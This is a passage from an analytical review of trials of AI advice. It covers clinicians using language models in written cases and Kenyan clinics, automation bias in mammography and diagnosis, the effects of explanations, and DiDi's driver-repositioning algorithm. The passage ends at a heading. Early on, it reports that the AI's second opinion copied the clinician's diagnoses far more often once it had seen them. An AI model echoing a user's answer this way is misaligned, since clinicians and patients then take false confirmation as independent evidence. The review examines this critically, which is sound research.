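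The order of the opinions mattered more for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that would most affect a patient. On these parts, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Among clinicians who got the AI's opinion second, scores on these parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The trial did not assess how much harm the 12 declines would have done.

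The clinician's answers also influenced the AI's second opinion, even though the model was instructed to analyse the case before considering them. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each arm. When the AI was given the clinician's answers, its own list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it was not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

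Clinicians naturally treat an AI's agreement as confirmation, but agreement is weaker evidence if the AI copies their answer. Suppose a clinician is right 75% of the time on a yes-or-no question and an independent AI is right 85% of the time. When they agree, they are right about 94% of the time. If the AI instead copies the clinician in half of all cases, they are right only about 83% of the time when they agree, although the clinician sees the same agreement on the screen.

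If the AI answers first, the clinician's answer can't influence it, but the AI's answer may influence the clinician. A hospital could avoid both problems by having the software analyse the case before it receives the clinician's answer, and hiding the result until the clinician has committed to an answer.

The gain of 7 to 10 points was much larger than the 2-point gain in the first trial, although both trials used GPT-4 and the same cases. Everett and colleagues attribute the difference to the collaborative design. That is plausible, but nobody randomised physicians between the plain chatbot and the custom one, and fewer participants in the later trial were new to such tools.

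### Warnings in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer instead of a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of training and a year's internship. In early 2024, Penda gave its staff a language model that they could consult by pressing a button. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda then rebuilt the tool, called AI Consult, so that staff got advice without having to ask for it.

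Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the new version, which works more like an alert than a conversation. Whenever a clinician finishes part of the patient's record, such as the symptoms or the prescription, GPT-4o reviews it and returns a colour. Green means no concern. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a serious concern and appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, though they can still keep their decision.

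From the end of January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinical officers. The software also checked the other half's records but did not show those officers the results, so the researchers could count how many visits in each group ended with an unresolved red warning.

At first the tool made little difference, and 35% to 40% of visits ended in red in both groups. In March, Penda started coaching its staff. Skilled users explained the tool to their colleagues, and teams discussed cases in which acting on a red warning had helped. Each clinician also learned how often they left warnings unresolved and how they ranked among their peers. The share of visits ending in red fell to 20% with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% without it. Coaching may not account for the whole drop, because engineers had also made the software faster and more reliable during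 the first month.

Physicians who knew nothing about the tool reviewed the records of 5,666 visits for errors. The table shows how much less common each kind of error was among clinicians with AI Consult.

| Kind of error | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% fewer | 32% fewer |
| Choice of tests | 14% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6% fewer | 16% fewer |
| Treatment | 4% fewer | 13% fewer |

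The first month's reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors could easily be due to chance. After coaching began, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. The median visit took 16 minutes with AI Consult and 13 without it.

Reviewers found diagnostic errors in 46% of the visits that ended with a red warning about the diagnosis, and in 21% of those that ended in green. They accepted the clinician's diagnosis in more than half of the red cases. These figures are rough because the reviewers often disagreed about what counted as an error. Pushing clinicians to clear every red warning would probably mean asking them to change some good decisions.

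The reviewers saw only the notes, and AI Consult encourages clinicians to write longer ones. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore be better documentation of the same care. In phone calls eight days after the visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than four in ten patients answered the call. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

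One patient in each group died after a visit in which AI Consult had raised red warnings. The patient in the AI group was an infant with low blood oxygen, and the warnings recommended giving oxygen. The pop-ups did not appear reliably in those early weeks, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. The patient in the other group was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician did not have access to the tool.

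In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) evaluated language-model advice in two Nigerian clinics. Health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after reading the model's feedback. To avoid relying on notes alone, the researchers had physicians at the clinic see the same patients and judge both versions without knowing which was which, and used laboratory tests to check for common illnesses.

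### The later randomised trial in Kenya

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether AI Consult improved patients' recovery. They randomised 103 clinical officers, who saw 9,691 enrolled patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

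Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because clinics contributed patients to the two groups in different proportions. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

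Clinicians using the tool again wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. But they did not clearly improve at prescribing antibiotics or malaria drugs, or at managing high blood pressure. Patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, while running the model cost about 4 cents per patient. The 4 cents excludes the cost of building and maintaining the system, but the tool may still be worth having even if its effect on health is small.

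The trial is also one of the few sources of data on how clinicians respond to a language model's advice with real patients. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed 20% of the warnings fully, followed 57% partly and rejected 23%. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 72% of cases, so it must have faulted many of the partial responses as well as the rejections. Low compliance may show good judgement with most drug alerts, but in this trial it seems to have meant that good advice went unused.

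Two features of the trial may have hidden some of AI Consult's benefit. Penda added no incentives to use the tool during the trial, although the earlier results had improved markedly once it coached and ranked its staff. The trial began four days after the earlier rollout ended, so many clinicians in the control group had probably just used the tool for eleven weeks. Korom and colleagues had found that users learned to avoid mistakes before any warning appeared, with the share of visits that started with a red warning falling from 45% to 35% in the AI group. If that learning lasted, it would have improved care in the trial's control group too.

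### Does a physician's review make AI less accurate?

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026), Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue that AI alone may soon do five tasks better than physicians who use AI: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing by guidelines and managing chronic disease. They leave out radiology, where AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians. They reject the physician Robert Wachter's view that care by AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

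They argue that AI is becoming better than physicians at these tasks. Once it is better, they write, human correction is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance" (quoted in Medical Economics). According to epocrates, they add that experts are especially reluctant to accept an algorithm's advice, and that regular use of AI may erode the skills needed to supervise it.

In simulations, language-model systems have diagnosed cases more accurately than physicians. Epocrates reports that OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 16% for internal medicine physicians on a subset of them. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study published in Science that October, in which generalist physicians and the company's system MAI-DxO worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On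 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

These results compare AI with physicians, but not with physicians who review its answers, so they do not establish the second step. Emanuel and colleagues cite the first trial by Goh's team as evidence for that step. In that trial, GPT-4 alone scored 92% and physicians using it scored 76%. This 16-point gap is the largest of the three trials with written cases. In the other two, physicians using AI scored 1 to 5 points below the AI alone, and neither trial found a significant difference.

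None of the three studies tested oversight in the usual sense, where a physician checks a finished recommendation and steps in if it looks wrong. Participants wrote their own answers with the model's help, and they could lose points just for listing less evidence than the model did. The AI-first arm of Everett and colleagues' trial came closest, and clinicians in that arm scored 85%, compared with 87% for the AI.

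The Kenyan trial offers Emanuel and colleagues better support, since clinicians seeing real patients often failed to act fully on good advice. But the AI in that trial was checking clinicians' decisions, so the trial did not test the effect of having clinicians check the AI's. A more direct test would randomise whether physicians could change the AI's plan for one narrow decision, such as adjusting a blood pressure drug.

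### What simulated cases leave out

Physicians' groups reply to these studies that medicine is more than a collection of tasks. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, made this argument, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. The argument is strongest against studies in which a simulation does part of the physician's work in advance.

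These language models relied on someone else to examine the patient. In the chest-pain experiment, physicians had to read the electrocardiogram themselves, while ChatGPT received a written summary that named the abnormality. This is less of a problem with MAI-DxO, which had to ask for its information, but a real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. AI Consult could not have listened to the child's chest, but she credits it with helping her catch a heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the defect.

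Records from real visits also have gaps. In three of the 12 safety reports from Penda's first study, AI Consult could not have prevented the problem because the clinician had not entered the necessary details or the patient had left before care was complete. Records often omit patients' preferences too, which can determine whether a biopsy is worthwhile. But an AI system could ask patients what they want, so this gap is more a weakness of the existing tests than a permanent limit on AI.

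More accurate models would not settle who is responsible if a hospital removed the physician and a patient was injured. Epocrates notes that regulation and liability rules assume a supervising human, and that payment systems have no category for care without a clinician. Governments and insurers could change this.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji urges caution because of medicine's long experience with quality improvement, which traditionally assesses the structure, process and outcomes of care separately. Simulated cases mostly test process. Penda's trial illustrates the difference between process and outcomes. Its clinicians wrote better diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failures did not clearly fall.

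Defenders of physician control also assume that physicians do well where the simulations fall short, and this needs testing. Whyte told Axios that he doubts people with chest pain want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. But in Goh, Bunning and colleagues' experiment, only 12% of physicians at first chose to send the patient to the emergency room. When the young adult with chest pain came to a Penda clinic, AI Consult generated warnings, hidden from the clinician, that recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs.

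## Wrong advice, explanations and clinicians' errors

A physician's review of AI advice protects patients only if the physician notices when the advice is wrong. Researchers usually study this by planting errors or selecting cases the software got wrong. Clinicians in these experiments missed many of the errors. It is harder to estimate how much harm missed errors cause in hospitals, where the advice is wrong less often.

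### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

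| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right after a wrong suggestion. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the radiologists never read without the AI, so we don't know how many of those 12 mammograms they would have rated correctly alone. The gap in accuracy therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones.

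In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British screening programme read 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, read them again with a commercial AI. The AI's errors were real, but the researchers chose the mammograms so that it was wrong on 28 of the 60. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers found to between five and six.

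False alarms did not cause similar harm. On the 14 cancer-free mammograms that the AI had wrongly flagged, readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these mammograms. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when they read without the AI, but only two did when they could see the AI's prompts, which had suspicion scores between 10% and 35%. The low scores may have reassured readers about spots they had already noticed. Rereading could also account for some of the change, since every reader used the AI in the second round.

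Eye tracking showed that readers fixated slightly less often on cancers the AI missed when they used it (0.44 times per second, down from 0.47 without it). This fits the idea that readers search less carefully when the AI marks nothing, but a 6% drop seems too small to explain why their detections fell by nearly half. Some readers probably saw the cancer but dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

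That reasoning would often be sound in ordinary screening, where women whose exams a good AI leaves unflagged almost never have cancer. But in this test set, 14 of the 20 unflagged exams showed cancer (70%), compared with 26 of the 40 flagged ones (65%), so readers who trusted the AI as much as it might deserve in a clinic were bound to do badly.

### Trained physicians with a faulty chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. The researchers gave half the physicians unaltered recommendations and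 gave the other half a version with serious errors inserted into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given advice containing errors. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the advice containing errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

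These averages include the three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the errors did no harm on those cases, they lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points on the other three. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did may have been closer to 40 points. But this trial had no unaided group either, and part of the loss is the missed benefit of correct advice.

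The training could teach physicians that language models make mistakes, but not which of the six answers contained them. To find out, a physician has to work through the case independently, which takes the effort the recommendation seemed to save. Participants had about 12 minutes per case. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists time pressure, fatigue, a weaker sense of personal responsibility and the habit of leaving mental work to the machine as possible causes, but the researchers did not test these separately. The trial also had no untrained group for comparison. Untrained physicians might have done even worse, so the training may have helped, but not enough.

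### When patients' results contradict the AI

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians eventually recognise a bad algorithm by seeing how their patients fare. They ran two online experiments, one with 105 physicians and one with 118.

The physicians imagined treating a rare disease with a drug not yet proven effective. They saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. An AI had labelled 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physicians decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

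The labels had no bearing on recovery or on how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Vinas and colleagues count 50 as the correct rating, whatever the label, because the drug raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points. In the second experiment, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

The table shows how many patients the average physician treated, how many recoveries those choices would typically produce, and the average ratings.

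| Drug and AI label | Treated (recovered) | Untreated (recovered) | Physicians' rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug, highly sensitive | 27 (19) | 3 (1) | 69.5 | 50 |
| Working drug, less sensitive | 17 (12) | 13 (3) | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, highly sensitive | 23 (16) | 7 (5) | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, less sensitive | 11 (8) | 19 (13) | 47.2 | 0 |

A physician had to compare treated patients in the two groups to check the labels, and these patients recovered equally often. Finding out whether the drug worked meant comparing treated patients with untreated ones, which in the second experiment would have shown that the drug did nothing.

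Physicians in both experiments concluded that the drug worked better for the "highly sensitive" patients. In the second, they also concluded that the drug worked, although it was useless. The ratings barely differed between the experiments, and the rating for "highly sensitive" patients was close to 70 both times, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have judged the drug by how many treated patients recovered, without considering how many would have recovered anyway.

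Because physicians trusted the labels, they also got poor evidence about the labels. In the first experiment, they left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients fared without the drug. Treating the 13 untreated "less sensitive" patients would have cured six or seven more of them.

Physicians had some excuse for believing the labels, because chance alone can easily make recovery rates differ by 14 points between groups of 27 and 17 treated patients. A physician who trusted the AI at the start would not have seen overwhelming evidence against it. Their belief that the useless drug worked is harder to excuse. Across all 60 patients, chance would typically shift the difference between treated and untreated patients by about 12 points, but physicians' ratings implied a benefit of 47 to 68.

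Physicians care more about real patients than fictitious ones, and know much more about them. Nobody told the participants whether the AI had been tested, and they may have assumed that it had. Vinas and colleagues had also found the same pattern among internet users with a classification that they did not explicitly attribute to AI, so the physicians may have trusted the labels as they would any official-looking classification. The physicians' stated attitudes to AI did not predict how strongly the labels swayed them.

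### Explanations as a remedy

An explanation might help clinicians notice that an AI's answer is wrong when they can't tell from the answer alone. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with deliberately biased models. The Hospitalist reports that the participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. About half saw only the AI's predictions, and the rest also saw images highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the AI.

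With an ordinary model and explanations, clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points. Biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. The explanations often contained a visible clue that the model was biased. For patients over 80, they highlighted low bone density, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. To use the clue, a clinician had to work out what the highlighted area meant and then decide to distrust the prediction.

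The breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, argues that such maps show which areas the software focused on but not why, and can make a wrong reading more convincing. The maps may also add little when the advice is good. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding a map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

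Written explanations are easier to understand but also more persuasive. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting an AI's prediction about a photograph of skin. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*. In one experiment, 623 laypeople each judged whether 12 marks were melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or harmless moles. The AI classified ten of the 12 correctly, close to its normal accuracy.

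| What laypeople saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence level only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. They apparently made people follow the AI more, without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Average accuracy still rose most with written explanations, because the AI was usually right. On these figures, a written explanation leads to higher accuracy than a prediction alone when the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. That calculation counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, although a patient would consider the missed melanoma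 worse.

The way the researchers produced the explanations helps account for this. One AI made the prediction, and a language model wrote reasons for it, whether it was right or wrong. When the first AI misclassified a harmless mole as melanoma, the language model's explanation cited differences between the mole's two halves. The explanations rarely invented features, but they often gave too much weight to ambiguous ones, and a layperson could not tell when they did.

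In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a harder task, naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph. Unaided, they put the right diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7, but the difference between the two gains was not statistically significant. Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that they resisted the wrong advice.

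That conclusion is open to doubt because physicians who get about one case in nine right have little accuracy to lose, and replacing one wrong diagnosis with another doesn't change their score. Medical students provide better support for it, since they did the same task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did. The physicians' caution also kept them from benefiting fully from good advice. With an AI that was right nearly 80% of the time, their first choice was right in only about a third of cases. The right diagnosis was among their three choices in about 60% of cases, so they probably often listed the AI's suggestion below their own.

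One clear benefit of written explanations was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08). The improvement held even when the AI was wrong. Physicians who recognize when they might be wrong can order a test or ask a colleague.

The form of a written explanation may matter too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested 101 American radiologists on 20 published cases, with or without advice from GPT-4, and did not correct the model's mistakes. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. Those who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, or a ranked list of five diagnoses, had smaller gains that could be due to chance.

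Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists accepted GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time when it showed its reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time when it gave a single diagnosis. This gives little support to the researchers' view that the visible reasoning helped radiologists catch errors. Part of the gain with step-by-step reasoning came from GPT-4 itself, which was right slightly more often when it reasoned that way (80%, compared with 75%).

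The ranked list seems more dangerous. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists accepted it 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages radiologists from considering others. But these rates are rough, because GPT-4 made only four to seven errors in each format, and not always on the same cases.

### Answering first, stating uncertainty and withholding predictions

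A clinician who records an answer before seeing the AI's has considered the case independently. Xu and colleagues randomised whether participants did this. The order made no significant difference to average accuracy once participants had made both their decisions, but it may have affected deference. Among physicians given written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher for those who saw the AI's answer first. This is weak evidence, because each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions.

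Having clinicians answer before they see the AI's advice probably protects them against wrong advice but makes them benefit less from correct advice. When Everett and colleagues randomised the order with a mostly accurate chatbot, clinicians did better on final diagnoses and next steps if the AI answered first. The case for clinicians answering first is stronger in mammography, because a radiologist who has already searched the whole image cannot search it less carefully when the AI fails to mark something. They may still dismiss a spot they noticed because the AI did not mark it.

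Another approach is to tell clinicians how far to trust each answer. Dratsch proposed showing the probability of each output, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted serious errors in the advice for three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating with a green, amber or red light. Each rating was the average of scores from three other language models.

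Physicians with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a useful gain from something a hospital could easily add, but the trial probably overstates it because the errors were planted. Other models should fairly easily detect a mistake that a person has inserted into ChatGPT's answer. If a case is misleading enough that ChatGPT itself gets it wrong, the other three models may get it wrong too, and the physician will see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis. The trial also tested the general accuracy figure and the lights together, so either could have produced the gain.

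A hospital could hide predictions that are probably wrong. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated this with emergency department records from two American hospitals. One model predicted, for example, whether a patient would die or need intensive care. A second model, the auditor, estimated whether that prediction was likely to be wrong or uncertain. If it was, the system hid the prediction.

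Brown and colleagues took clinicians' original decisions from the records and used rules to simulate how the clinicians would have responded to the predictions. No clinicians took part. The simulated clinicians changed their minds only when the AI rated a patient as sicker than they had. In those cases, they always changed their minds if the patient was elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and did so 20% of the time for everyone else.

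When the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, those who saw only the predictions that passed the audit did better than those without AI. This is fairly weak evidence for hiding predictions, because a more accurate AI might help clinicians even if the system hid nothing. The system also hides good advice whenever the auditor is mistaken. The laypeople in Xu and colleagues' study gained 8.6 points from a right prediction and lost 14.6 from a wrong one. At those rates, hiding a group of predictions helps only if more than 37% of them are wrong, about twice the AI's overall error rate of 17%.

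Real clinicians may also infer something from a missing prediction. The British mammography readers found fewer cancers when the AI showed nothing, and if a system hides a warning, an emergency physician might likewise take its absence as a sign that the patient is safe. It would be wiser to tell clinicians that the AI has no reliable prediction, as the sepsis system COMPOSER does when it labels a patient "indeterminate".

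### Do planted errors exaggerate the danger?

The AI's advice was wrong for 30% of the mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' main set, 47% of those in Taib and colleagues' and half of the cases given to the Pakistani physicians who received errors. Critics can fairly object that these experiments greatly overstate the average harm, because a hospital would soon switch off a system that was wrong so often. In the Pakistani trial, the errors lowered first-choice accuracy by 18.3 points when half the advice was wrong, which is about 37 points per affected case. If the AI were wrong in 2% of cases and each error did the same damage, the average loss would be 0.7 points, which correct advice in the other 98% could easily offset.

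A common argument is that rare errors are harder to catch because people stop looking for them. This is plausible, and may partly explain why the radiologists studied by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues rejected fewer of an AI's blood-clot findings over time. A proper test would need to randomly vary how often the AI is wrong, and none of the planted-error experiments did this.

Even if the reply is correct, it does not support the large average losses in accuracy, because an AI that is wrong in 2% of cases cannot lower accuracy by more than 2 points, however careless its users become. The reply matters more when a hospital keeps a physician in the process specifically to catch rare errors, because the physician's value then depends on how many they catch. The experiments suggest that physicians will miss many of them.

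A low overall error rate can also hide a high one in a particular group of patients. If an AI is wrong for 2% of patients, and all of them belong to a group that makes up 4% of the total, half of its advice about that group is wrong, as in the Pakistani trial. A physician who sees mostly good advice has little reason to suspect this and may treat too few patients from the group to notice. Pesapane suggests that radiologists write a line in a log whenever they disagree with the software, so that after a year the department can see where the software fails. The log would miss errors that radiologists accepted, so the department would also need to check the AI's readings against later diagnoses.

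## Telling drivers where to go: the algorithm and its field trials

Unlike advice to a doctor about one patient, advice to a driver can become worse when other drivers are advised too, because a good place to wait becomes a poor one once twenty other cars are heading there. Software that advises drivers therefore has to predict both where passengers will be and how many cars its own advice will send there.

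### What a place is worth to a driver

*Real-world Ride-hailing Vehicle Repositioning using Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains how DiDi computed its advice. The software divides a city into hexagonal cells. It uses records of past trips to estimate how much a driver in a given cell at a given time can expect to earn from then on. This amount is the cell's *value*, *V*.

Each past trip provides an estimate of the value of the cell where it began, made up of the fare and the value of the cell where the trip ended. Income further in the future counts for less, by a factor γ = 0.92 for each time step. For a trip that earned *R* over *k* steps, the estimate is

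(*R*/*k*)(1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹) + γᵏ × *V*(cell where the trip ended).

Suppose a trip pays 20 over two steps and ends in a cell worth 50. The fare contributes 10 + 9.2 and the destination contributes 42.3, for a total of 61.5. If the same trip ended in a cell worth 30, the total would be 44.6, so the destination can matter as much as the fare.

When a driver is idle, the software compares staying put with moving to each of the six neighbouring cells. A separate model estimates *p*, the chance of getting a request there. In simplified form, and before discounting for travel time,

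value of moving to a cell = *p* × *V*(with a request) + (1 − *p*) × *V*(without one).

The software looks two moves ahead. In DiDi's simulations, this earned drivers over 10% more than looking one move ahead, while looking four or five moves ahead did worse because errors in the estimated chances accumulated. If a long trip has left the driver in a large area with little demand, the neighbouring cells look equally poor, and a longer search picks a more distant destination such as the town centre.

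### Why the best cell can't be everyone's destination

Suppose 30 idle drivers can each reach cells A, B and C. A has 10 more requests than the cars already there can serve, B has 8 more and C has 12 more. The software, relying mostly on past trips, rates A 3, B 2 and C 1. If it sends all 30 drivers to A, the highest-rated cell, 10 get a trip and 20 don't, while 20 passengers in B and C have no car.

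DiDi's system spreads drivers out by choosing each one's destination at random, with better chances for higher-rated cells. If *q* is a cell's rating, then

chance of choosing a cell = exp(*q*) / sum of exp(*q*) over all the cells.

Here the chances of being sent to A, B and C are about 67%, 24% and 9%, so about 20 drivers go to A, 7 to B and 3 to C. Together they get 20 trips. The drivers sent to the lower-rated cells, B and C, all find passengers, while half of those sent to A do not.

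Too few cars still go to C, so the system also corrects the ratings for current shortages:

corrected rating = *q* + α*g* if *g* is above a threshold β, and *q* otherwise.

Here *g* is the shortage of cars in the cell, α sets the strength of the correction, and the threshold makes the system ignore small shortages. With α at 0.2, the best setting in DiDi's simulation, and a threshold of 10, only C qualifies for a correction, and its rating rises from 1 to 3.4.

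| Method | Cars sent to A, B and C | Trips |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone to the top-rated cell | 30, 0, 0 | 10 |
| Random spreading | 20, 7, 3 | 20 |
| Random spreading with the shortage correction | 10, 4, 16 | 26 |

An exact plan would send 10, 8 and 12 cars and serve everyone. DiDi's researchers preferred the looser method because an exact plan is more sensitive to errors in the forecasts of supply and demand. In a simulation with 1,600 guided cars, random spreading raised hourly income by about 10%, and another simulation showed a further gain from the shortage correction. The two-move search was too slow for fleets of this size, so the researchers trained a neural network to rate each move directly.

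### DiDi's randomised trial

DiDi first tested the advice in a two-week trial with 61 experienced drivers in three cities. About half, chosen at random, received recommendations on where to go when idle, and the rest decided for themselves. This was a demanding comparison because experienced drivers know their city and the ordinary app already shows them live demand.

Overall, drivers who received advice earned up to 2.6% more per hour. The gains were larger among drivers without preferential matching, a perk that gives drivers with high service scores better access to requests. Among drivers without this perk, the average income rate was 6.1% higher with advice in City B and 13.1% higher in City C. The gain was smaller in City A, where cars were scarce and drivers were seldom idle.

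It makes sense that drivers with more idle time would benefit more, but the trial had only about ten drivers per group in each city. The 13.1% figure is also hard to interpret if 2.6% was the largest overall gain in any city, as the wording suggests. Either drivers without preferential matching made up less than about a fifth of the group in City C, or a couple of people, or drivers with preferential matching earned less when they got advice.

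The trial also provides little evidence on whether drivers would follow such advice without being paid to. DiDi rewarded drivers for each completed move and paid them a daily bonus if they were online for at least five of the eight hours from 11am to 7pm and missed no more than three moves. The researchers wanted to compare the algorithm's recommendations with the drivers' own choices, which is easier if drivers follow the recommendations.

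The researchers then calculated income only from drivers who had met the daily requirements. Drivers without advice had no recommended moves to miss, so this part of the rule could exclude data only from the advised group. If advised drivers tended to stop following the advice on bad days, excluding those days would raise the group's average income even if the advice was useless.

### Why faithful followers earned more

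Among the drivers who received advice, those who followed it closely earned 9% more on average than those who did not (4% more at the median). DiDi's researchers regard this as support for the algorithm, but the drivers who followed it closely may have been more diligent ones who would have earned more anyway.

A driver can also seem to follow suggestions more closely on a good day because there are fewer to miss. Suppose a driver completes 80% of suggested moves every day. On a busy day with five suggestions, the driver misses one. On a slow day with 20, the driver misses four, which breaks the three-miss rule. If the researchers used that rule to decide who followed closely, the slow day counts as a failure to follow, even though the driver completed the same share of moves on both days.

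The trial's figures suggest something like this happened. Advised drivers who met the requirements earned at most 2.6% more than drivers without advice. If they also earned 9% more than advised drivers who did not follow the advice closely, then the less compliant drivers earned about 6% less than drivers without advice. Ignoring an optional message is unlikely to reduce a driver's income by 6%, so differences in drivers or days probably explain much of the 9%, although the two comparisons may not cover exactly the same drivers.

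### The larger DiDi trial

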